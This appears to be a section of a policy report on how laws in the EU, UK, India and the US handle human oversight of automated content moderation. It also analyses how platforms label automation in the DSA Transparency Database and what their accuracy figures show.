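Regulation 2021/784 gives a company one hour to remove terrorist content after a national authority orders it to. Companies do not have to use automated tools, but if a company exposed to terrorist content uses technical tools against it, Article 5(3) requires safeguards, "in particular through human oversight and verification", to keep the tools from removing other material.

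The one-hour limit applies to content named in an order. An official has already judged that content, so the company mainly has to find it and take it down. The requirement of human oversight applies to material that the company's own tools find, for which the regulation sets no one-hour limit. A company can therefore comply with both rules by carrying out orders automatically and having reviewers check what its classifiers flag.

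They can still conflict in practice. An order may arrive overnight at a company with no night staff. The company can ask for a review of an order from another EU country, but it has to remove the content first. Repeatedly missing the deadline can bring fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, while wrongly removing a news report about an attack brings no comparable fixed penalty. Companies therefore have reason to use software to find and remove similar posts before they receive an order.

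### Child sexual abuse material

EU privacy law restricts the scanning of private messages. Regulation 2021/1232 created a temporary exemption so that messaging and webmail services could voluntarily look for child sexual abuse material. Services using the exemption had to ensure human oversight and, where necessary, human intervention. A person also had to confirm any newly detected material or suspected grooming before the service reported it to the police or a child protection organisation.

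This rule required a person to look at an image before it was reported, unless someone had already identified the image as abuse. Such prior review is rare in EU moderation law. Whether someone has already judged an image also matters in the American cases on hash matches. The EU rule avoided the dispute in those cases for images nobody had judged before by requiring that review.

In 2024, lawmakers extended the exemption to 3 April 2026, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed another extension, to April 2028. Without the exemption, a service needs another legal basis for scanning private messages, and the safeguards, including human confirmation, no longer apply. The regulation has never covered the scanning of public posts.

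### News media

Under the European Media Freedom Act, the largest platforms must send a media outlet their reasons and give it 24 hours to reply, or less in a crisis, before they restrict its content for breaking their terms. To qualify, the outlet must first declare that it meets certain conditions, such as editorial independence. If the outlet later complains, the platform must prioritize the complaint.

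The delay gives a person time to read the reply, though the Act does not state that a person must. The outlet can use the reply to supply context that software may lack. If a European outlet had shared the video of the Pakistani parliament speech, it could have explained before any removal that it was reporting on the speech. Platforms may still act sooner against illegal content and, in some cases, to protect children or reduce serious risks to society.

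### Why the AI Act's human oversight rule does not apply

The EU AI Act's article on human oversight applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The list of high-risk uses includes some in hiring, education, policing and the courts, but not content moderation. The European Parliament wanted to add the recommender systems of large social media platforms, but lawmakers left them out of the final text. Recital 118 instead refers to the DSA's rules on how very large platforms assess and reduce risks.

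A language model that a platform uses for moderation may also fall under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Those rules include requirements for documentation and, for the most powerful models, risk assessment, but they do not require a person to oversee each use.

The Commission can add uses to the Act's high-risk list, but only in areas the list already covers. Moderation itself is not one of those areas, though a tool intended to influence elections could fall within one. The employment area includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance, so software that scores reviewers on how often they agree with a classifier could be high-risk even though the classifier is not.

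### The United Kingdom

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 accepts automated, human and mixed decisions. When a platform judges whether content is illegal, section 192 requires it to use all relevant information that is reasonably available. What counts as reasonably available depends partly on whether people, software or both make the judgement. This could let a platform consider less context after it automates, because a human reviewer may be able to read the conversation around a post when a classifier processes only the picture.

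Platforms must explain in their terms what proactive technology they use to meet their duties on illegal content. Users can complain if that technology removes their content in a way the terms did not lead them to expect. The Act does not give them a right to have a person decide the complaint.

The regulator, Ofcom, gives more detail in its codes of practice. Platforms do not have to follow the codes, but those that do count as having met the corresponding duties. The first code on illegal content, in force since March 2025, recommends that certain services use hash matching to find child sexual abuse material and that human moderators review an appropriate proportion of the matches. Software can then remove most matches without prior review while people check some of them, much as Griffin and Stallman propose for complaints. The right proportion depends partly on how accurate the technology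 is.

The Act also has a rule on news media similar to the EU's. The largest services generally have to notify a recognised news publisher and consider its response before acting against its content.

### India

Under India's 2021 rules for online intermediaries, large social media companies should try to use automated tools against depictions of rape and child sexual abuse, and against exact copies of certain content they have already removed. The same rule requires "appropriate human oversight" and periodic review of the tools' accuracy, fairness, any tendency towards bias, and effect on privacy. A company can meet this duty to oversee its tools without judging each removal.

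When a large company removes content on its own initiative under its rules, it must generally notify the user first and give them a chance to dispute the removal. The DSA does not require this advance notice for ordinary users.

In February 2026 the government shortened several deadlines. Companies now have three hours, instead of 36, to remove content after a court order or government notice. For intimate images and certain kinds of impersonation, they have two hours, instead of 24, after the affected person complains. The rule on human oversight did not change, but a person now has less than a tenth of the previous time to consider a complaint.

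### The TAKE IT DOWN Act in the United States

US federal law has no general counterpart to the DSA's complaint rules. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, covers intimate images published without consent, including computer-generated ones. Since May 2026, the Act has required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

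A request must identify the image and include a signature, contact details and a good-faith statement that the person did not consent. The Act doesn't require anyone at the platform to judge whether the statement is true. It also gives the user who posted the image no right to appeal, and it protects platforms from liability for removing material in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful. A platform that automatically accepts every complete request would therefore face little legal risk under the Act for wrongful removals.

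A removal request starts with a human judgement, but the person making it is a party to the dispute. That person is usually also the best judge of whether they consented. The risk is false requests, such as one from a politician who wants to remove a lawful but embarrassing photograph. Software can check whether a request is complete, but it cannot tell from the picture alone whether the person consented to its publication.

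### What a deadline does to human review

If 600 requests arrive at once and each takes a reviewer three minutes, the work takes 30 hours. With a 48-hour deadline, the platform needs only one reviewer on duty at a time. With a two-hour deadline it needs 15 at once, and with a one-hour deadline it needs 30. A shorter deadline therefore requires the platform to keep enough reviewers on duty for its busiest moments.

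If only five reviewers are on duty, they can judge 200 of the 600 requests in two hours. The platform must then either miss the deadline for the other 400 or let software decide them. Enarsson argues that short time limits in European rules also implicitly require automation, even in laws that emphasise context.

A fine for missing the deadline also lowers the software's removal threshold, just as the risk of a lawsuit does. If the fine raises the cost of a missed violation from 5 to 40 in the earlier worked example, the threshold for a platform without reviewers falls from 67% to 20%. The platform should then remove a post even if it is three times as likely to be lawful as unlawful.

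France's Constitutional Council recognised this problem in June 2020, when it struck down the main parts of a law on online hate. The law would have given platforms 24 hours to remove manifestly illegal hate speech that users had reported. The Council concluded that the difficulty of the judgement, the short deadline and the penalties would encourage platforms to remove reported content whether or not it was manifestly illegal.

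| Rule | What starts the clock | Time limit | Who has judged the content by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU terrorist content regulation | Order from a national authority | 1 hour | The authority |
| India, orders | Court order or government notice | 3 hours | A court or official |
| India, intimate images | Complaint from the affected person | 2 hours | Only the person complaining |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Request from the person shown | 48 hours | Only the person making the request |
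| EU hate speech code, voluntary | Report of hate speech | 24 hours for most reports | Only the person or group reporting it |

Short deadlines displace less human judgement when a court or an authority has already considered the content, though officials can be wrong too. They displace the most when the platform itself has to decide whether a complaint is justified. India's two-hour limit is therefore a bigger problem for human review than the EU's one-hour limit, even though the Indian limit is twice as long.

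Platforms still have good reason to act quickly on intimate images. Each hour online can add viewers and copies, while a lawful photograph taken down for a day can usually be restored. A platform could hide the image automatically when it receives a complete request and have a person review that decision within a few days, so that a wrongful removal would not last long. For this to work, the law has to require the review as well as the fast removal, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires only the removal.

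### The Santa Clara Principles

The main voluntary standard in this area is the Santa Clara Principles, which a group of civil society organisations and academics published in 2018. Under that version, companies should publish figures on removals, notify affected users and offer an appeal. Several large companies, including Apple, Facebook, Google and Reddit, endorsed it. A broader coalition revised the principles in 2021.

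The principles are clearer than the DSA about who should decide an appeal. They call for review by a person or panel not involved in the original decision, and the 2021 version adds that reviewers should know the language and cultural context of the content. A reviewer relying on a rough translation of the Urdu speech would not meet this standard. The principles also say users should be able to submit further information, which Meta has now committed to allow in the EU.

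The 2021 version also covers the first decision. Companies should use automated processes to identify or remove content or suspend accounts only if they have sufficiently high confidence in the quality and accuracy of those processes, whether or not people also review the results. The principles do not define "sufficiently high", so each company can set its own threshold. They also suggest faster appeals when timing matters, such as for political content during an election.

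## What platforms report as automated

When a platform restricts a user's content in the EU, it must send its reasons to both the user and the European Commission's public database. Each entry must indicate what part software played, so anyone can count the decisions reported as made by software alone. But platforms label similar decisions so differently that this count can be badly misleading.

The European Commission's *API and Schema*, a technical guide for platforms, lists two required fields on automation. "Automated detection" takes yes or no. "Automated decision" takes one of three values: fully automated, partially automated or not automated.

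If a user reports the photograph of the street fight and software removes it before anyone at the platform sees it, the platform should enter "no" for detection and "fully automated" for the decision. If a classifier flags the photograph and a reviewer judges it without help, the right entries are "yes" and "not automated". The right entries are less clear when the reviewer sees a suggested label first, or when the reviewer finds a violation and software picks the sanction. "Partially automated" would fit both cases.

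### The undefined decision process

The Commission's guidance defines a fully automated decision as one in which "the entire decision-process was carried out without human intervention". In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) quote this definition and point out that the database's documentation never defines the decision process.

Suppose a classifier removes a photograph and nobody at the platform looks at it. A lawyer wrote the rule, contractors labelled the training examples, a manager set the threshold, and a team checks a sample of removals every week. If the decision process starts when the software first scans the photograph, the removal was fully automated. If the process includes the training or the weekly checks, people intervened, and the platform can report the removal as "partially automated". Under the broadest definition of the process, no decision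 is fully automated, because people build every system.

Trujillo and colleagues propose that only what people do with the particular post, account or group should count as human involvement. If nobody reviewed a photograph, the decision about it would be fully automated, no matter who trained or tested the classifier. This is close to this report's definition of a computer-automated decision. They also propose giving the detection field the same three values as the decision field, because the guidance describes it as showing "to what extent" software found the content, and a yes-or-no answer cannot show extent.

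The Commission revised the database's fields in July 2025, but its list of changes doesn't include either of the two fields on automation. One error message in the technical guide still lists the permitted values for "automated decision" as yes and no.

### What the 43% measures

In early September 2026, the home page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* reported that 43% of decisions were fully automated. The figure covered 3.8 billion statements that 367 platforms had filed over 180 days, so platforms had labelled about 1.6 billion decisions as fully automated.

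Most of these decisions were probably not about social media posts. Two of the three most common violations were unsafe or prohibited products and missing consumer information. Google Shopping filed 67.8% of all statements in the database's first 100 days. *DSA statements of reasons*, an analysis on a personal website, also reports that Google Shopping filed the large majority of statements, almost all of them about product listings. The eight largest social networks filed 630 million statements in the second half of 2025. At that rate, they would account for about a sixth of the recent total.

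The share of fully automated decisions can therefore change a lot without any platform changing how it moderates. Suppose a marketplace labels 80% of its decisions as fully automated and all other platforms label 20% of theirs that way. The overall share is 60% if the marketplace files two-thirds of the statements and 40% if it files one-third.

The mix of platforms has changed since the database opened in September 2023. Only 16 platforms filed statements in the first 100 days, all of them very large. Smaller platforms had to start filing in February 2024. A fall in the overall share since those first months could mean that people now make more of the decisions, that platforms with less automation have joined, or that a large platform has changed its labels.

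A fair comparison would follow the same platforms over time and look at each separately. Doing this from scratch is now difficult because, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the daily files can be downloaded for 18 months before they go into an archive. Researchers who want the earliest statements need a copy that somebody saved.

### Eight social networks, two sets of numbers

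Platforms also publish transparency reports with totals for each period. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations* gave these reports a common format, with data collection starting in July 2025 and the first reports due in early 2026. Since the reports and the database describe the same moderation, researchers can check one against the other.

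In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared all 630 million statements that eight social networks filed in the second half of 2025 with the networks' own reports. Several networks were still using almost the same automation labels as in the 2023 study, which covered the database's first 100 days.

| Platform | Statements, July to December 2025 | Labels in late 2023 | Labels in late 2025 |
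|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 169.3 million | 92% fully automated | 91% fully automated |
| Facebook | 184.1 million | None fully automated | None fully automated |
| Instagram | 53.2 million | None fully automated | None fully automated |
| Pinterest | 169.1 million | 98% found without automation, then decided with partial automation | 99% the same |
| X | 0.2 million | All without automation | Nearly all without automation |

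**Facebook and Instagram.** In its own reports for late April to September 2023, Meta counted 46.7 million automatic removals on Facebook (94% of all removals of unpaid content) and 75.1 million on Instagram (98%). Yet it labelled none of its decisions in either study as fully automated.

Trujillo and colleagues suggested in 2023 that Meta may choose the label "partially automated" because its staff check how accurate the software is. They disagreed with that choice, and they seem to be right, because checking a classifier's accuracy is human-on-the-loop supervision and doesn't involve a person judging each post it removes.

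The label greatly affects the totals. Facebook and Instagram together filed 237 million statements, 38% of the eight networks' total. If Meta relabelled them all as fully automated, the share of fully automated decisions on these networks would rise by 38 percentage points without any change in its moderation.

Some real changes in automation also don't show up in the labels. Meta reportedly sent about half of its review requests to language models in 2025. If a model replaces the only person who would have looked at a post, the label should change from "partially" to "fully automated". But Meta still reported no fully automated decisions for the second half of that year.

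Pinterest's labels are hard to believe for a different reason. It reported finding 99% of the content it acted on without automation, and nearly all of its statements concerned action on its own initiative. That would mean its staff found about 920,000 violations a day without help from software or user reports. If one Pin in a hundred broke a rule, they would have had to look through about 92 million Pins a day.

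In its own report, Pinterest instead attributes a very high share of its moderation to software alone. One possible explanation is that a person judges one image, software then removes every other Pin that contains it, and Pinterest counts the copies as found by a person because a person found the first one. If so, these are hash-matching decisions, which are automated under the definitions used here. This would also help explain why the median Pin had been up for 372 days when Pinterest acted.

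X labelled nearly all of its decisions as made without automation, but dated almost all of them to the day the content was posted. The database records only dates, so "the same day" could mean a delay of several hours. But if reviewers worked around the clock and took an average of two hours, about one decision in twelve would be dated the day after the post. Either X acts much faster than that, which suggests automation, or some of the dates or labels are wrong.

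X's statements are also a small and odd sample. X files them only for illegal content and labels nearly all of it as synthetic media, a category meant for things like AI-generated images. X's own report includes 20.9 million actions under its own rules that don't appear in the database. Trujillo and colleagues found the report much more detailed and consistent than the statements, and suspect that separate teams prepare the two.

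**TikTok.** TikTok's labels are the most plausible of the five, but its own reports have not always agreed with the database. TikTok reported that software removed 45% of the content it took down in September 2023, excluding advertisements. The figure in the database was 95%, for a period that only partly overlapped. By late 2025, the automated shares in the two sources were fairly close, but the sources differed more in the number of actions.

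### Actions without a statement

For actions that platforms take on their own initiative under their own rules, the number of statements in the database should match the number of actions in the reports.

| Platform | Statements in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
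| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |
| YouTube, user content | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| YouTube, advertisements | 49.0 million | 48.3 million |

The reports contain about 169 million more actions than the database. For user content, YouTube reported more than 170 times as many actions as it filed statements for, so the database contains very little about how YouTube moderates videos and comments. An automation rate calculated from YouTube's statements mostly reflects how it moderates advertisements.

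Missing statements explain only part of the disagreement. For YouTube's advertisements, the two counts nearly match, but YouTube reported a much higher share of automation in its own report than in the database.

The sources also differ on who found the content. Snapchat attributed 1.76 million statements to legal notices from outsiders but counted only 2,961 such actions in its report. If the lower number is right, Snapchat found much of the content it attributed to outsiders in some other way, perhaps with software.

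Trujillo and colleagues do not say which source is correct. Platforms may count the same events differently, assign them to different periods or make mistakes in either source. Late filing also means that a total based on filing dates can include many decisions from an earlier period. The median delay between a decision and its statement was 18 days for TikTok and 31 for X, and TikTok filed nothing on 36 days of the half-year and X filed nothing on 52.

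Unreliable labels also weaken research that depends on them. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) analysed 439 million statements from the same eight networks and found that automated decisions tended to be faster and to apply uniformly across the EU. But TikTok filed more than half of the eight networks' statements in the first 100 days, so these patterns may partly reflect how TikTok differs from the other networks.

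They also noted that the database lacks data on language. None of the eight networks stated the language of the content in the first 100 days, and the field is still optional. The database therefore can't show whether a platform relies more on software for languages like Urdu or Maltese, where Meta's employees and other critics expect the most mistakes, than for English.

### The accuracy figures

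The new reports must also give the accuracy of automated moderation, its precision (the share of its actions that were right) and its recall (the share of violations it caught). Trujillo and colleagues collected the platforms' overall figures.

The last column of the table is calculated from the other three. It shows what share of the tested content must have broken the rules if all three figures describe the same sample.

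| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | Below about 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | Below about 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | No possible value |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | About 96% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.998 | 0.9865 | About 75% |
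| YouTube, user content | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | About 1.1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 0.977 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | About 59% |

To see where the last column comes from, let *A* be accuracy, *P* precision, *R* recall and *v* the share of the sample that broke the rules. The software misses *v* × (1 − *R*) of the sample. It correctly acts on *v* × *R*, and for each correct action it makes (1 − *P*)/*P* wrongful ones. Together, the missed violations and wrongful actions are all of its errors, or 1 − *A*. Solving for *v* gives

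*v* = (1 − *A*) / (1 − 2*R* + *R*/*P*)

For YouTube's user content, the estimated share of posts that break the rules is 0.0108 divided by 0.9987, or about 1.1%. In a sample of a million posts, that is around 10,814. The software would have caught 16 of them, missed the other 10,798 and wrongly acted against about 3 harmless posts.

YouTube's accuracy figure of 98.9% means roughly 10,800 errors. Software that never removed anything would have made 10,814, so it would also have been 98.9% accurate. The figure is high almost entirely because most posts are harmless.

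The figure of 3 violations caught by YouTube's software in every 2,000 seems implausibly low. YouTube may have counted a violation as caught only if software removed it without a reviewer, in which case recall would mainly measure how much of the work people do. But that doesn't fit well with the rest of YouTube's report, which describes much more automation than YouTube's entries in the database do. Alternatively, YouTube may have calculated the three figures from different samples, which would make the 1.1% meaningless.

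Facebook's accuracy figure of 100% must be rounded, because its software missed almost half of the violations. Accuracy could round to 100% only if violations were rare in the sample, so Facebook's recall of 52% is much more informative than its accuracy.

If 96% of TikTok's sample broke the rules, it can't be a random sample of what people post. It may consist of videos and comments that software or users had already flagged. Removing everything in the sample would have been 96% accurate, better than the 92% that TikTok reported for its software. Recall also means less on such a sample, because the sample leaves out violations that nobody flagged. TikTok's recall of 94% is therefore not evidence that its software misses a smaller share of violations than Facebook's.

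Snapchat reports 95% recall, 94% precision and 84% accuracy for its software, but these figures cannot all describe one sample. For every 1,000 violations, 95% recall means the software caught 950 and missed 50. With 94% precision, it also wrongly acted on about 61 harmless items. That makes 111 errors in a sample of at least 1,061, so accuracy should be about 90% or higher. Snapchat may have averaged figures from different countries or tested different things for each measure.

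Platforms were also supposed to give these figures for each of the EU's 24 official languages. Only Facebook and Instagram covered them all. X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of content. A figure for Belgium combines Dutch, French and German, so it could hide a classifier's poor performance in one of them.

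The figures would be much easier to interpret if each platform published the number of correct removals, wrongful removals, missed violations and harmless posts left up, and explained how it chose the sample and who decided the right answers. Readers could then calculate all three measures and easily spot an impossible combination like Snapchat's.

### Four cases under three sets of rules

Even if platforms filled in the database perfectly, its labels would not match those of data protection law. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, published by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes the EU guidance on Article 22, which describes a solely automated decision as one with "no human involvement in the decision process". The database's definition uses almost the same wording but lacks the guidance's condition that a "token gesture" does not count as involvement.

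The table applies both definitions, and the ICO's reading of UK law, to four ways of removing a post. The last two columns show only whether the decision is solely automated, not whether its effect on the user is serious enough for the law to apply.

| How the post comes down | Definitions used here | Database | Article 22 of the GDPR | ICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software finds an exact copy of a file that a reviewer once judged | Automated | Fully automated, or partially if the first review counts | Probably solely automated | Not necessarily solely automated |
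| Software removes a new post because of its high score | Automated | Fully automated, but Meta seems to enter "partially" | Solely automated | Solely automated |
| A reviewer sees a suggested removal and approves it with one click | Automated if the reviewer did not judge the post | Partially automated | Solely automated if the reviewer had no real influence | Solely automated if the involvement was not meaningful |
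| A classifier flags a post, a language model agrees and software removes it | Automated | Fully automated | Solely automated | Solely automated |

The most important disagreement is over one-click approval. A platform could have reviewers approve 100 million removals a year this way and truthfully report that none were fully automated, while a data protection authority might consider all of them solely automated. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a similar case in recruitment. A manager weighs one candidate's score, profile and answers, while another candidate may be rejected because of a low score, even though the rejection happens "by the click of a human hiring manager".

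Definitions differ on when the decision begins if a new post exactly matches a file that was judged earlier. The ICO counts the earlier judgement as part of the decision, so the software may only be carrying out a person's decision. Under the definitions used here, the decision begins with the new post, which no one has judged. The database's definition allows either interpretation.

The language model's second opinion gets the same label everywhere because no person is involved, but a platform may call it a "review". If the platform reports the decision as "partially automated" because the post went through two stages, readers will probably assume that a person handled one of them.

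The database also can't show how many decisions Article 22 covers, because it records the sanction but not its effect on the user. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* advises an organisation to apply the safeguards to everyone if it can't tell who is seriously affected.

### Fields that would make the reports comparable

Trujillo and colleagues want the Commission to define solely, partially and non-automated moderation more precisely, and to have software check the reports for errors before publication. Better definitions would help, but three labels will always group some very different cases together. Asking platforms a few factual questions would leave them less room for interpretation.

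| Extra field | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Did a person judge this item before the action? | Whether there was prior review, as opposed to a later check or supervision of the software |
| How many items did the same human judgement cover? | Bulk actions, and copies removed because of one earlier review |
| Did the reviewer see a suggestion first? | Whether automation bias could have affected the decision |
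| How many seconds did the reviewer have the item open? | One-click approvals |
| What kind of software was involved? | Exact matching, similarity matching, keyword rules, a classifier or a language model |
| What language was the content in? | Where the platform relies most on software |
| Did the user appeal, who decided the appeal, and what was the result? | How often each kind of decision is later reversed |

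These fields would separate all four cases. For the exact match, the high score and the second opinion, the answer to the first question would be no, and the kind of software would distinguish them. For the one-click approval, the answer would be yes, and the other fields would show that the reviewer saw a suggestion first and viewed the content for perhaps three seconds. A regulator could then apply its own definition to the same facts instead of accepting the platform's label.

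The fields would have to be compulsory, since platforms often leave optional ones blank. They might also lead reviewers to leave posts open longer than necessary to look thorough. Publishing the viewing time for each decision could let employers and outsiders monitor reviewers more closely. Platforms could instead publish the distribution of viewing times for each type of decision and give the individual records only to regulators.

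Somebody also has to check that the answers are true. The database doesn't include the moderated content, so a reader can't judge whether a person plausibly spent time on a post. A regulator could ask a platform for the review logs behind 1,000 randomly chosen statements marked "partially automated". If no reviewer had opened the post in 700 of those cases, the same would very probably be true of between 67% and 73% of all the platform's statements with that label.
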